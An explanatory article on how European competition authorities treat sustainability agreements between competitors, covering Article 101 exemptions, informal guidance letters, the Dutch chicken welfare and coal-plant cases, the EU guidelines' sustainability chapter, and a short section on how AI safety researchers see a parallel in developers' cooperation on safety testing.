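# Informal clearance of sustainability agreements by European competition authorities

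## Why competitors ask an authority before agreeing on a public goal

Competition law in Europe forbids rival firms to make agreements that restrict competition, with no general exception for agreements with a good purpose. Authorities use informal clearance to keep that rule from stopping useful cooperation. Firms describe a planned agreement, and the authority tells them whether it expects to object, without taking a formal decision. Since 2022 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition rules, has offered this for sustainability agreements, which are agreements between competitors that pursue an environmental goal or, in the EU and Dutch definitions, a social one. The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) make similar offers.

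### The first-mover disadvantage

In an invented example, a paint maker spends €10 on producing each tin. A cleaner process would keep solvents out of the local river but raise the cost to €11. Most buyers compare prices, and few know how the paint is made. If the firm switches alone, it either absorbs the extra euro or charges for it and loses customers to rivals that still pollute. If every paint maker switches, they all bear the same cost and none is at a disadvantage. So none of them switches, even though each may prefer a clean industry to a dirty one.

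A firm that becomes greener before its competitors can face a first-mover disadvantage. According to the law firm De Brauw's *Antitrust and ESG* (2025), the firm's efforts can make cheaper, less sustainable competitors more attractive to customers, so firms look for a way to move together. The Commission gives a narrower example in its *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), which deal with cooperation between competitors. A company pays to launch a sustainable product and explain its merits to consumers, and competitors then launch their own sustainable versions and benefit from demand they did not pay to create.

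How long an agreement can be justified depends on whether it addresses free-riding on a launch or a lasting cost gap. Free-riding on a launch is an early problem, and the Commission refers to agreements that may be necessary "in an initial phase". A cost gap can last longer because, if paint buyers do not care about the river, the clean firm's paint will still cost a euro more after ten years.

Galli and Santoni (2026) argue in *Green Rules, Fragmented Fields*, a comparison of European approaches, that the law adds to the disadvantage. Competition law may hold a firm liable for coordinating with competitors to phase out a dirty input, but generally not for undercutting greener rivals with a cheaper, dirtier product.

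Pollution is a negative externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who make and buy the product. The Commission holds that governments should deal with such costs primarily through public policy and regulation, leaving agreements between firms to address what regulation does not solve. If a statute requires firms to behave in a certain way and leaves them no room to compete, the prohibition on restrictive agreements does not apply to that behaviour. Firms are not exempt if a government merely encourages them to agree among themselves.

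### What Article 101 prohibits

Suppose no law is expected to require less polluting paint, and paint makers agree to switch to it together by a fixed date. The river would be cleaner, but buyers would probably pay more and could no longer choose the cheaper paint. Whether the firms may make this agreement depends on Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between firms that may affect trade between member states and that have the object or effect of restricting competition. "Agreement" here includes decisions of trade associations and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation without reaching an actual agreement. An agreement that breaches Article 101 is automatically void, and the parties risk fines of up to 10% of their group's worldwide turnover in the preceding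 year, as Galli and Santoni point out.

A restriction by object is an agreement so plainly harmful to competition that an authority need not prove its effects. The standard cases are fixing prices, dividing up customers and limiting output. The EU courts interpret this category strictly, so the Commission first examines an agreement's content, aims, and economic and legal context. If it then classifies the agreement as a restriction by object, the parties cannot use a small market share as a defence.

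An environmental subject does not protect the parties either. The Commission treats an agreement between competitors to develop their technology no further than the legal minimum for sustainability as a restriction by object, and cites its Car Emissions decision of July 2021. In the Trucks cartel, which drew the record fine of €3.8 billion according to Galli and Santoni, manufacturers colluded on truck prices, on the timing of new emission technologies and on passing the cost of those technologies to customers.

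All other agreements break the rule only if they restrict competition by effect. To establish this, an authority has to compare the market with how it would have looked without the agreement and find that price, output, quality, variety or innovation is appreciably worse. The outcome depends largely on how strong the parties are. Competitors with a combined market share of 10% or less generally do not restrict competition appreciably, unless the restriction is by object.

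An authority would probably judge the paint agreement by its effects, as long as each firm stayed free to set its own price. If the makers also agreed on how much of the extra euro to add to the price of each tin, they would have restricted competition by object, regardless of the state of the river.

### The four conditions for an exemption

An agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful. Article 101(3) exempts it if it meets four conditions, and it must meet all of them. The burden of proof lies with the firms. In outline, and with the paint makers as the example, the Commission reads the conditions as follows:

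- The agreement must bring objective benefits, by improving production or distribution or by promoting technical or economic progress. Cleaner production can count. The paint makers would have to explain how exactly their agreement reduces the contamination of the water, and estimate by how much.
- The restriction must be indispensable. The firms must show that they reasonably need the agreement, and each restriction in it, to obtain the benefits, and that no less restrictive and economically practicable route exists. If enough buyers would pay for clean paint, one firm could sell it alone and the agreement would generally fail here.
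- Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefits. "Consumers" means the direct and indirect customers for the product, in this case everyone who buys the paint, from wholesalers to households. What they gain must at least make up for what they lose.
- The agreement must not let the parties eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. Paint makers that share a process but go on fighting over price, colour and durability are in a far better position than makers that have stopped competing altogether.

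The first-mover disadvantage helps show that an agreement is indispensable, because it explains why no firm can deliver the benefit alone. It does not help satisfy the fair share condition, which an agreement like this one is most at risk of failing. Paint buyers pay the extra euro, but much of the benefit goes to people who live along the river, many of whom buy no paint. The three authorities differ mainly on how far such collective benefits count (*Preventing environmental damage through sustainable cooperation*, on the legal news site Lexgo, 2023).

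British law has the same structure. The Chapter I prohibition in the Competition Act 1998 corresponds to Article 101(1), and section 9 contains the exemption, with equivalent conditions. The CMA's summary of its *Green agreements guidance* gives an example close to the paint makers' case, in which an agreement raises prices because a more sustainable input costs more. Such an agreement may be permissible if the firms can show that the benefits to the product's buyers outweigh the extra they pay. The Netherlands has its own version of the prohibition in Article 6 of the Dutch Competition Act, which applies alongside the EU rule.

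### Why firms are left to judge for themselves

Until 2004, firms could notify an agreement to the Commission and ask for an exemption. Regulation 1/2003 ended that system, so firms must now assess their own agreements at their own risk. An agreement is valid without prior approval if it meets the four conditions for exemption, and void from the start if it does not. Self-assessment works fairly well when the benefit is a lower price, because firms can compare the saving and the harm in money. It is harder when the benefit is cleaner water, which has no market price, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the market.

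Opinions differ on how serious the resulting doubt is. The Commission maintained in its *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022) that firms are close to the facts, have plenty of published guidance, and can assess their agreements reliably in the vast majority of cases. According to Galli and Santoni, firms and others who answered its call for contributions in September 2020 had asked for more clarity on sustainability. These positions are compatible, since most agreements may well be easy to judge while the hard ones may be those with the most at stake. In the hard cases, a company's lawyers have to weigh a ten-per-cent fine against a benefit to the general public, and a cautious legal department can stop the plan without any prosecution.

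### What informal guidance is

Informal guidance is an authority's non-binding written view on whether a planned agreement complies with competition law. The authority gives it on request, in a document called a guidance letter. Three other instruments can look similar but give firms different things.

A binding exemption is a formal decision that a particular agreement is lawful. The Commission granted these under the old notification system. Regulation 1/2003 still lets it declare by decision that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, but only in exceptional cases. It has apparently never done so, according to Wolters Kluwer's *European Commission Changes its Policy on Providing Guidance*. A guidance letter creates no rights, and national authorities and courts may disagree with it. In principle, the Commission will not fine applicants for acting on its letter in good faith, though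 it may reopen the matter.

A block exemption is a regulation that covers a whole class of agreements. Firms that meet its terms are safe without asking an authority. The EU has block exemptions for certain research and development agreements and certain specialisation agreements, in which firms divide production, as Czapracka, Harjula and colleagues (2023) explain in *The New EU Horizontal Cooperation Antitrust Rules*. It has none for sustainability agreements as such, though a sustainability agreement can use an existing one if it is also, say, a joint research project that meets the terms.

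A decision not to investigate concerns the authority's own time and priorities. The ACM has announced that it will not further investigate certain agreements that reduce environmental damage if an initial review shows that they plausibly meet its criteria. As Lexgo stressed, the Commission can still take a different view of the same agreement, so the firms could be fined. A guidance letter at least contains the authority's legal reasoning, which firms can check against their own case and others can read once the authority has published it.

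The Commission does not have to issue a guidance letter when firms ask for one. Under its notice, the request must raise a question that existing law and guidance leave unclear, and the answer must be useful beyond the applicants, for instance because the products are economically important or because other firms are likely to want similar agreements. The Commission will not answer hypothetical questions, so the firms' planning must be fairly advanced. These conditions are looser than before. The Commission had offered informal guidance since 2004, but under conditions so strict, and so strictly interpreted, that firms hardly ever used it, according to Wolters Kluwer. It seems to have concluded from a couple of comfort letters it issued during the COVID-19 crisis that companies needed answers more often than it had assumed.

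### How the three systems came about

The Dutch authority moved early, and De Brauw credits it and other national authorities with prompting the Commission to look for a common European approach. The main steps were these:

- 2020 and 2021: the ACM published two successive drafts of guidelines on sustainability agreements.
- 3 October 2022: the Commission issued its revised Informal Guidance Notice, which covers novel questions of any kind and not only those about sustainability.
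- 1 June 2023: the Commission approved its new guidelines on cooperation between competitors, with a chapter on sustainability agreements and a promise of informal guidance on them. The guidelines appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 21 July.
- 4 October 2023: the ACM adopted a policy rule on its oversight of sustainability agreements, in place of its drafts.
- 12 October 2023: the CMA published its Green Agreements Guidance, together with an open-door policy, a standing offer of informal guidance on environmental agreements.

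### The interest from AI safety

People concerned with AI safety look to this model because they see the paint maker's problem in their own field. A developer that holds back a new system for further safety tests bears the delay alone, while rivals that test less can take its customers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns of a race to the bottom on safety and argues that fear of competition law may deter the leading developers from cooperating to prevent it, even though most joint testing and sharing of incident reports would probably survive a legal challenge in the United States. An agreement to pause development is riskier, since it looks like a limit on output. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, had already drawn the comparison with environmental agreements, noting that these had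 sometimes run into trouble with competition law and suggesting that regulators give AI companies clear guidance on which safety agreements they permit. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust*, had examined fourteen forms of cooperation between AI developers under Article 101. By September 2026, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in an American court over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, basing their complaint on the companies' own public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

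## The Dutch chicken welfare agreement and the test of consumer benefit

In 2013 the Dutch chicken industry agreed to replace the cheapest chicken in supermarkets with chicken raised in slightly better conditions. The ACM objected because it calculated that shoppers would pay more for the improvement than it was worth to them. People still very often cited the case as an obstacle to sustainable production five years after the objection, according to the ACM's *Welzijn kip van nu en 'Kip van Morgen'* (2020).

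### What the chicken industry agreed

In February 2013, organisations of poultry farmers, meat processors and supermarkets agreed on a new minimum standard called Chicken of Tomorrow. By 2020, the supermarkets would sell only chicken that met it. The birds would belong to a slower-growing breed and live 45 days instead of 40, with 19 to a square metre instead of 21. They would have more straw and at least six unbroken hours of darkness. Farmers would also use fewer antibiotics and emit less ammonia and fine dust. Supermarkets could still sell chicken raised to higher standards, such as organic meat or meat with stars from the Better Life label, which the Dutch animal protection society runs. The agreement did not cover prices, butchers, market stalls or exports.

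The agreement restricted competition because it took away a choice. The participating chains sold about 95% of the chicken that Dutch consumers bought, so regular chicken would almost disappear from the market, as the ACM pointed out in January 2015. Foreign producers that did not meet the standard would also lose these customers, which brought the plan under Article 101 as well as Dutch law. The ACM published its analysis as a worked example for other firms. It advised the organisers to change the plan, but they shelved it.

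### How the ACM put a price on animal welfare

The ACM counted better animal welfare as a benefit only as far as consumers valued it. It measured this by their willingness to pay, the most they would pay for the improvement. Mulder, Zomer and colleagues (2014), in *Economische effecten van 'Kip van Morgen'*, estimated this for the ACM from a survey of 1,603 households. They explained to respondents how farmers keep chickens, then asked each one 15 questions. In each question, the respondent chose one of two kinds of chicken or neither. The chickens differed in seven respects, including lifespan, space, outdoor access, stunning at slaughter, and price, which ranged from €4 to €12 per 500 grams.

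Economists can work out from such choices what people would pay for a single feature. They assume a respondent picks the option with the highest utility, where utility is a weighted sum of the features and the price, plus a random term. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight on price gives the feature's value in euros. One fewer bird per square metre had a weight of 0.032 and each euro of price had a weight of 0.284, so the extra space was worth about €0.11 per 500 grams. An extra day of life was worth about €0.023. The Chicken of Tomorrow offered two fewer birds per square metre and five extra days of life, worth a total of €0.34 per 500 grams, or €0.68 per kilogram.

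Respondents cared far more about features that the agreement left out. They would pay €2.20 per 500 grams for access to the outdoors and €3.17 for certainty that the bird was fully stunned. Chicken with one Better Life star had both, and respondents valued it at almost €12 per kilogram more than regular chicken. Shops charged only about €3 more, yet sold little of it. The ACM concluded that shops were explaining the label badly. Alternatively, people may say in a survey that they would pay more than they actually do in a shop. In that case, the €0.68 estimate is probably too high as well, which would strengthen the ACM's objection.

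### The sum per kilogram

Mulder and colleagues valued the reduction in ammonia and fine dust at €0.14 per kilogram of chicken breast. They used shadow prices, which are estimates of what a kilogram of pollution costs society, so this amount was not limited to harm suffered by chicken buyers. They added nothing for public health, because farmers had already cut antibiotic use below the agreement's target. Adding the €0.14 to the €0.68 gave total benefits of €0.82 per kilogram.

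Slower growth, extra feed, emptier barns, transport and slaughter added 22.2 cents to the cost of each kilogram of live bird. Breast meat makes up 16% of a bird's live weight, and the economists assigned the whole cost to it, which gives about €1.39 per kilogram of breast. They then divided this by 95%, the supermarkets' share of breast sales, to get €1.46. Buyers would lose €0.64 on every kilogram.

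The economists also tried other ways of valuing animal welfare, including asking people directly what they would pay. The loss varied but never disappeared:

| Method | Animal welfare | All benefits | Balance after €1.46 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice survey, buying nothing allowed | €0.68 | €0.82 | −€0.64 |
| Choice survey, forced to choose a chicken | €0.92 | €1.06 | −€0.40 |
| Direct question, all answers | €0.25 | €0.39 | −€1.07 |
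| Direct question, answers above zero only | €0.77 | €0.91 | −€0.55 |

The agreement failed the fair share condition because the benefits covered little more than half of what buyers would lose. The ACM thought the plan would fail the other conditions too, though it examined them less closely. It did not accept the first-mover argument, because supermarkets were already using animal welfare to compete for customers. With all the large chains taking part, only about 5% of the market would be left to sell regular chicken.

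The €1.46 is the weakest number in the calculation. Peter van Horne, the poultry economist who had worked it out, objected in Pluimveeweb's *Kritiek op ACM-rapport Kip van Morgen* that it was the supermarkets' extra cost, and that they would not necessarily pass it on in full. He also thought it wrong to charge all of it to breast meat. A slaughtered bird weighs about 70% of its live weight, so spreading the 22.2 cents over the whole carcass gives roughly €0.32 per kilogram, less than half of what respondents would pay for the welfare gain in breast meat. Buyers of legs and wings would then bear part of the cost, but the survey used breast prices, so it did not establish what the improvement was worth to them. The table varies only the value of animal welfare, so it does not show the effect of allocating the cost differently.

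### The coal plants

The ACM had made a similar calculation in September 2013. Dutch employers, unions, environmental groups and the government had reached a national Energy Agreement, which included a plan by electricity producers to close five 1980s coal plants early. The producers' association asked the ACM whether the plan was lawful. The ACM replied with an analysis, much like today's guidance letters, that it expressly did not regard as a formal opinion.

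The five plants made up about 10% of Dutch generating capacity, and without them more expensive plants would have to run more often. In its *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt*, the ACM expected wholesale electricity prices to rise by 0.9% on average from 2016 to 2021, costing users €75 million a year. In return, the closures would prevent the following emissions each year:

- 1,500 tonnes of nitrogen oxides, worth €9.40 per kilogram
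- 2,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, worth €5.40 per kilogram
- 100 tonnes of fine dust, worth €44.30 per kilogram

Together these were worth about €30 million, which left electricity users €45 million a year worse off.

The closures would also have cut Dutch carbon dioxide emissions by 4.7 million tonnes a year, but the ACM gave this almost no weight. Power plants need allowances to emit carbon dioxide under the EU's emissions trading system. If Dutch plants used fewer allowances, other companies could buy the unused ones and emit more, so the ACM assumed that total emissions would stay the same. The outcome depended on this assumption, because valuing the carbon dioxide at about €10 per tonne would have closed the gap.

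The producers also said they would invest in offshore wind only if the closures went ahead. The ACM refused to count that benefit, because it did not follow directly from closing the plants.

### Whose benefits should count

Critics objected that both calculations left out those with most to gain, which in the chicken case were the chickens. Their suffering had no weight of its own, so even a large improvement would have been worth nothing if shoppers had been indifferent to it. *Animal welfare, consumer welfare, and competition law* (Bos, van den Belt and Feindt, 2018) sets out the argument that this confuses two kinds of value: people in a shop act as consumers with a budget, but as citizens they may think that nobody should keep animals in such conditions. An opinion survey reported in Motivaction's *Factsheet Publieksonderzoek Kip van morgen* lends this some support, as 65% of Dutch people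 viewed the agreement positively and 4% negatively. However, those respondents could approve without paying anything, whereas the ACM's economists repeatedly reminded their own respondents of the household budget.

The agreement might still have failed if the ACM had counted the chickens' welfare directly. Welfare experts told the ACM's economists that chickens raised under the agreement would probably have as many injuries and walking problems as regular ones, or slightly fewer. Even the animal welfare group Wakker Dier concluded from the ACM's analysis that the improvement was too small.

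A survey of today's shoppers also leaves out future generations. Dolmans (2021), in *Sustainability Agreements and Antitrust*, argued that competition drives firms to use up natural resources at the expense of children and grandchildren, and that it helps only where enough customers will pay for clean products. Inderst and Thomas (2022), in *Reflective Willingness to Pay*, proposed a more modest change. Because shoppers often act from habit or respond to special offers, an authority should ask what they would pay after receiving information and thinking about it. The ACM's economists had already partly done this by informing respondents first. They had also found that people would pay €0.75 more per 500 grams for a type of chicken that many others bought, which suggests that some shoppers hold back because they expect few others to buy it. In a companion paper, Inderst and Thomas (2022) suggested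 also accounting for likely changes in preferences. Under either of Inderst and Thomas's proposals, people not yet born still count only if buyers care about them.

The coal case raised the same question about people who breathe cleaner air without paying a higher price for it. Henk Don, a member of the ACM's board, replied to critics in an October 2013 newspaper article, *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market*. He wrote that the ACM had not judged whether closing the plants was good for society. The law requires that buyers be compensated, he argued, so that producers cannot choose a public interest themselves and use it to justify harming their customers. He considered making buyers pay for benefits to others a political decision, which the government can make through democratically approved legislation.

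The economist Maarten Pieter Schinkel reached a similar conclusion in *Competition and Sustainability* (2022). He warned that counting benefits to outsiders moves wealth from buyers to non-buyers, and perhaps from poor to rich. It also lets firms offer less sustainability for the same price increase, because more people's benefits go into the total. He used the coal plan to illustrate the risk of greenwashing, in which a cartel does as little as possible for the environment and raises prices as much as possible. He used the chicken plan to illustrate the risk that governments leave to companies matters that the governments should regulate.

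Don's argument is strongest when companies choose the goal themselves. It is weaker for the coal plants, since the government had supported and signed the Energy Agreement. Bos and colleagues describe a middle course recommended by the government's Social and Economic Council and the Dutch Bar Association, in which politicians would define the public interest and companies could then regulate themselves under set conditions. That would address the concern about companies choosing their own goals, but buyers might still pay for other people's benefits without full compensation. In the drafts that led to its 2023 policy rule, the ACM moved partly towards its critics' position on environmental damage. The Commission counts collective benefits only to the extent that the people who receive them overlap with the buyers.

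### What supermarkets did without an agreement

During 2016 and 2017, every Dutch supermarket chain replaced regular fresh chicken with its own slower-growing kind. When the ACM compared these chickens in June 2020, almost all met or exceeded the industry's planned standard. The plan allowed 19 birds per square metre, while Albert Heijn, the largest chain, allowed 15 or 16 and Jumbo 13.5. Both chains' chickens lived 49 days. Chicken with a Better Life star or an organic label rose from 11% of fresh supermarket chicken in 2014 to 21% in 2018.

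The ACM concluded that the agreement had probably been unnecessary and that an independent label can be an effective alternative. Its chairman, Martijn Snoep, said in *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable* that companies had been "perfectly able to switch of their own accord". In the study itself, however, the ACM could not rule out that progress would have been faster if it had approved the plan. It also did not know whether the chains had acted independently or had kept to the spirit of the agreement. All of them switched within about two years, which is consistent with either a shared target or competition. They were also under pressure from Wakker Dier, which publicly shamed supermarkets that sold fast-growing chicken. According to Bos and colleagues, the shared concept helped to standardise better practice even without a formal agreement.

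The ACM also saw evidence that consumers were now willing to pay more than the €1.46 it had once thought too much, provided that the improvement was larger. The growth of the Better Life label supports this, because shoppers who bought labelled chicken could have chosen cheaper chicken from the same shelf. Sales of unlabelled chicken are weaker evidence, because by 2019 supermarkets had almost no fresh chicken from fast-growing breeds left, and shoppers could no longer choose the old product at the old price. The ACM's figures show that unlabelled breast meat rose from roughly €6.60 per kilogram in 2014 to €8.40 in 2019, before adjusting for inflation.

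In August 2021 the last of the supermarket chains promised to sell only fresh chicken with at least one Better Life star by the end of 2023, as Poultry World reported in *A better life for all Dutch supermarket chickens*. Resource's *Ban on cut-price chicken may lead to successful food transition* (2021) put regular chicken at about €6 per kilogram, the Chicken of Tomorrow at €8 and Better Life chicken at almost €12. Shoppers would therefore still lose the cheap option, and would pay more for its replacement than under the agreement that the ACM had opposed. Competition law allows this as long as each chain decides for itself.

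## The sustainability chapter of the EU horizontal guidelines

Chapter 9 of the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors covers agreements like the one the Dutch chicken industry had planned. Firms can use it to assess their own agreement by checking first whether Article 101 applies, then whether the agreement restricts competition, and finally whether a restrictive agreement meets the four conditions for an exemption.

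### Which goals count

The European Commission bases its definition of sustainability on United Nations texts. Development is sustainable if the way people use resources now leaves later generations able to meet their own needs. The concept has economic, environmental and social dimensions, and the social dimension includes labour and human rights. The Commission gives a non-exhaustive list of goals, which includes fighting climate change and pollution, a living income, resilient infrastructure, innovation, less food waste, healthier diets and animal welfare.

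Some national definitions are narrower. Galli and Santoni explain that Austria's 2021 statutory exemption covers agreements whose benefits contribute substantially to an ecologically sustainable or climate-neutral economy, and that the Austrian competition authority excludes social aims from it. They also describe one of the few cases in which a European authority has examined a social goal in substance. In March 2023 the Belgian authority assessed a plan to close the gap between actual and living wages in the banana supply chain. It found the plan compatible with competition law, partly because a third party would monitor the results.

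Sustainability agreements are not a separate legal category. If paint makers jointly research a cleaner process, they must read the guidelines' chapter on research agreements together with Chapter 9. Where the two conflict, the firms may rely on the more favourable one.

### Disguised cartels

Competitors cannot escape the prohibition simply by referring to a sustainability goal. But if they substantiate that sustainability is the agreement's main object, and this raises reasonable doubt about whether the agreement is harmful enough to be a restriction by object, the authority has to examine its effects. This does not apply if the firms use the agreement to disguise price fixing, market sharing, or limits on output or innovation.

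Firms can also restrict competition by object while carrying out a genuine standard. They do so if they agree how to pass on its extra cost, as in the paint example, or if they agree to put direct pressure on competitors to stop selling products that do not meet the standard.

Kloub, Carroll and Daïnesi Signoret (2023), in *Sustainability Agreements in the EU*, argue that the Commission deliberately made it easier to avoid the by-object category. Under the case law, firms that point to an agreement's benefits for competition must prove them and show that they are relevant, specific to the agreement and sufficiently significant. Kloub et al. argue that under Chapter 9 firms need only substantiate their sustainability purpose, so authorities will judge most or all genuine sustainability agreements by their effects.

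That is probably too optimistic. The purpose must also cast reasonable doubt on the harm, and the Commission, citing the same case law in a footnote, adds that the pursuit of the goal must not be uncertain. Competitors who sincerely wanted to cut emissions by capping their production would still be agreeing to limit output.

### Agreements outside Article 101

The Commission gives four examples of sustainability agreements that generally fall outside Article 101:

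- Firms may agree on their internal conduct, for instance to remove single-use plastics from their offices or print fewer documents.
- They may set up a database of suppliers that, say, pay living wages, as long as the agreement does not oblige anyone to buy from particular suppliers or forbid it. The database should not reveal who supplies whom.
- They may run joint campaigns about the environmental impact of what customers buy, but not advertise particular products together.
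- They may agree to comply with a binding international treaty that a signatory state has not fully implemented or enforced. Compliance must be the agreement's only aim, and the treaty must contain a sufficiently precise requirement or prohibition, such as a ban on child labour or on certain pollutants.

The exclusion for treaties goes furthest, because it lets competitors jointly keep products off the market. The Commission's general explanation for the exclusions is that the agreements they cover do not affect price, quantity, quality, choice or innovation. That is true of an agreement to print fewer documents, but an agreement to stop selling a product reduces choice. Kloub and colleagues argue more convincingly that competition law need not preserve competition from products that should not be on the market, a reason they trace to the ACM's draft guidelines.

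Kloub and colleagues' clearest example is the Minamata Convention on mercury, which sets dates for phasing out certain batteries and fluorescent lamps. Large retailers could agree not to stock products that breach it. They also suggest that clothing brands could rely on an air pollution convention under which states undertake to use the best available technology that is economically feasible. That phrase seems too open to be sufficiently precise, and Kloub and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how the Commission will apply the test. The Commission limits the exclusion to international law, but Galli and Santoni report that Belgium's guidelines of April 2026 extend it to national and EU rules that authorities have not yet fully implemented or enforced.

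Firms may also be able to rely on an exception to Article 101 that the Commission mentions only in a footnote. The Court of Justice has accepted that an agreement may fall outside the prohibition if its restrictions are inherent in pursuing a legitimate objective and proportionate to it. In July 2026 the Court confirmed that this exception can cover a football federation's rules on players' agents, even though the agents are not members of the federation, according to Latham & Watkins' *The CJEU next wave on sports and competition*. A week later it applied the same test to the agent rules of FIFA, the world football federation. Macfarlanes' *ROGON, RRC Sports and the football ecosystem* reports that the Court found two of those rules directly incompatible with the prohibition and left the rest to the referring German court. These cases concerned bodies that regulate a sport, and it is much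 less clear whether rival manufacturers could rely on the exception for an environmental rule they set for themselves.

### The soft safe harbour for standards

The most common sustainability agreements set standards. Competitors may agree to phase out a polluting process, use packaging that is easier to recycle, or give farm animals more space. Often they set only the goal and leave each firm to choose its own technology. The Commission does not regard an agreement as a standard if it limits how much of a product each firm makes.

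The soft safe harbour is a list of six conditions. If a standard meets all of them, it is unlikely to restrict competition appreciably:

1. The procedure for developing the standard is transparent, and all interested competitors can take part.
2. Firms that do not want to join have no direct or indirect obligation to comply.
3. Participants may bind themselves to the standard, but each must remain free to go beyond it.
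4. Participants exchange only the commercially sensitive information that is objectively necessary and proportionate for developing, adopting, implementing or modifying the standard.
5. Every firm has effective and non-discriminatory access to the result, including any label or logo, and firms that did not help to develop the standard can adopt it later.
6. Either the standard does not lead to a significant rise in price or a significant fall in quality, or the participants together hold no more than 20% of any market it affects.

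The Commission illustrates the price alternative with breakfast cereal. Producers have made their boxes bigger to attract shoppers, which wastes about 15% of the packaging material. The producers, who together hold 100% of the market, agree to limit the excess to 3%. This cuts packaging costs by about 10%, and because packaging makes up 6% of the wholesale price, that price falls by around 0.5%. The producers' market share is irrelevant because the price does not rise.

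The market share alternative covers standards that make products more expensive. In the Commission's example, fruit traders create a label for tropical fruit from growers who pay living wages and do not use child labour. Labelled fruit costs more, but the traders' market shares, which include both labelled and unlabelled fruit, range from 12% for pineapples to 20% for mangoes.

The 2022 draft was stricter. According to LexBlog, the Commission added the 20% alternative and explicit permission for participants to bind themselves to a minimum only in the final version. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Setting a standard for sustainability guidance* (2023) called the binding minimum a "step change" for firms that want to use standards.

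The safe harbour is less useful for ambitious plans. Conventus Law pointed out that an industry-wide scheme usually brings larger benefits but is likely to exceed 20% of the market. A small group of firms may qualify but achieve little. The Commission notes that if only two of ten washing machine producers give up their more polluting models, buyers can switch to the other eight, and pollution hardly falls. A whole industry qualifies only if its standard costs buyers almost nothing, so the paint makers from the earlier example, who would all switch and add a euro to the price of each tin, would probably not qualify.

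Failing a condition does not create a presumption that the standard is unlawful, but the agreement then needs an individual assessment. In the Commission's example of an agreement that passes this assessment, a label covers 85% of the clothing sold in the EU. The participating brands and shops sell only clothes whose makers earn a minimum wage, and these workers' wages have risen by 20%. Since wages are about 30% of the cost of producing a cotton shirt, its factory price rises by at most 6%. Brands and retailers add 200% to 300% to that price, so the shop price rises by no more than 1.5% to 2%. Surveys find no statistically significant increase, and the Commission concludes that the agreement does not fall under Article 101(1).

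Even when a standard meets all six conditions, the Commission or a national authority can intervene if the standard appreciably restricts competition, for example because several standards together push up prices.

### When regulation already exists or is coming

A standard or other agreement that restricts competition needs an exemption. The Commission examines whether the restriction is indispensable before turning to the fair share condition, because firms cannot count the effects of an unnecessary restriction when they weigh benefits against harm.

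Firms cannot justify a restrictive agreement as necessary to meet a sustainability requirement that EU or national law already imposes on each of them, because the legislator has decided that each must comply individually. For example, paint makers legally required to remove a solvent could not defend a restrictive joint plan to remove it.

Companies can defend an agreement that goes substantially beyond the legal standard. They can also agree to reach the law's goal more cheaply or quickly, as long as the law allows this and they meet all its requirements. According to LexBlog, the draft mentioned only lower cost, and the Commission added speed in the final version.

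Speed matters most when a law has a distant deadline. If a law banned the solvent from 2030, the paint makers might defend a joint switch in 2028. They could presumably count only the two extra years of cleaner water as a benefit, since the ban would bring the rest anyway.

The Commission has no separate rule for proposed laws. A proposal imposes no obligation, so it should not rule out an agreement. But the sooner the law is likely to take effect, the less the agreement adds.

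Because the EU's emissions trading system caps total emissions, the Commission assumes, as the ACM did in the coal plants case, that cuts by participating firms do not reduce the total unless the number of allowances also falls.

Where no regulation solves the problem, firms have to explain why the market does not solve it either. They may show that buyers misjudge the product, for instance because they notice a higher price today but overlook later savings. A sustainability label may also need many participants to cover its fixed costs. If the firms also agree not to sell anything without the label, they must show why the label alone would not be enough.

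### Three kinds of consumer benefit

The fair share condition requires that the buyers of the product, taken together, end up no worse off. The Commission lets firms count three kinds of benefit towards this, separately or in combination.

Individual use value benefits come from using the product. Vegetables grown with organic fertiliser may taste better or be healthier, and a product made of a more durable material than plastic may last longer. A lower price is also a benefit of this kind. If detergent makers all switch to concentrated liquid in smaller bottles, they save on materials, transport and storage, and buyers may pay less.

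The Commission's longest example relies mainly on such benefits. All producers of washing machines agree to stop selling the three least efficient classes, which make up about 35% of sales. People who would have bought one of these machines now pay at least €40 to €70 more. The average buyer recovers the difference within one to two years through lower electricity and water bills, and the overwhelming majority do so within four years. The machines last at least five years. The producers had already tried and failed to change buyers' habits with advertising. The Commission considers an exemption likely, since the producers still compete on price and other features.

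Individual non-use value benefits come from buyers' concern for others. Some people choose a washing liquid because it pollutes the water less, even though it cleans no better, or pay more for furniture made from sustainably grown wood. Firms can measure these benefits through willingness to pay, as the ACM did for chicken. The Commission warns that survey answers may overstate or understate what people really want. The questions should therefore give enough context and allow for social norms, habits, what people know, and what they expect others to do. Firms should also avoid projecting their own preferences onto consumers.

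Collective benefits reach a wider group than the buyers, whether or not buyers care about them. An agreement to phase out a polluting technology may produce cleaner air that nobody would have paid for individually. Competition authorities normally weigh harm and benefit within one market, but the EU courts have accepted benefits on a related market if substantially the same consumers receive the benefits and suffer the harm. The Commission applies this reasoning by analogy to benefits that people receive outside any market, such as clean air.

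The chapter explains the limit on collective benefits with two examples. Drivers who have to buy cleaner, more expensive fuel also breathe the cleaner air, so their share of that benefit can count. People who buy clothes made of sustainable cotton mostly live far from the fields where farmers use less water and fertiliser, so the benefit to that region does not count as a collective benefit. It can count only to the extent that buyers would pay more for such clothes out of concern for the region.

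### What firms must prove about collective benefits

Firms that rely on collective benefits must do four things:

- describe the benefits clearly and provide evidence that they have occurred or are likely to occur
- define clearly who receives them
- demonstrate that the consumers in the market substantially overlap with the people who benefit, or form part of them
- demonstrate that the consumers' share of the collective benefits, together with any individual benefits, outweighs the harm they suffer

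The Commission considers reports by public authorities and recognised academic organisations especially valuable as evidence. Where firms have no data for a calculation, they may use other evidence, provided it shows a clearly identifiable positive impact on consumers that is not marginal. If the benefits arrive later than the price increase, firms must discount the value of those benefits and show that the benefits also make up for the loss in the meantime.

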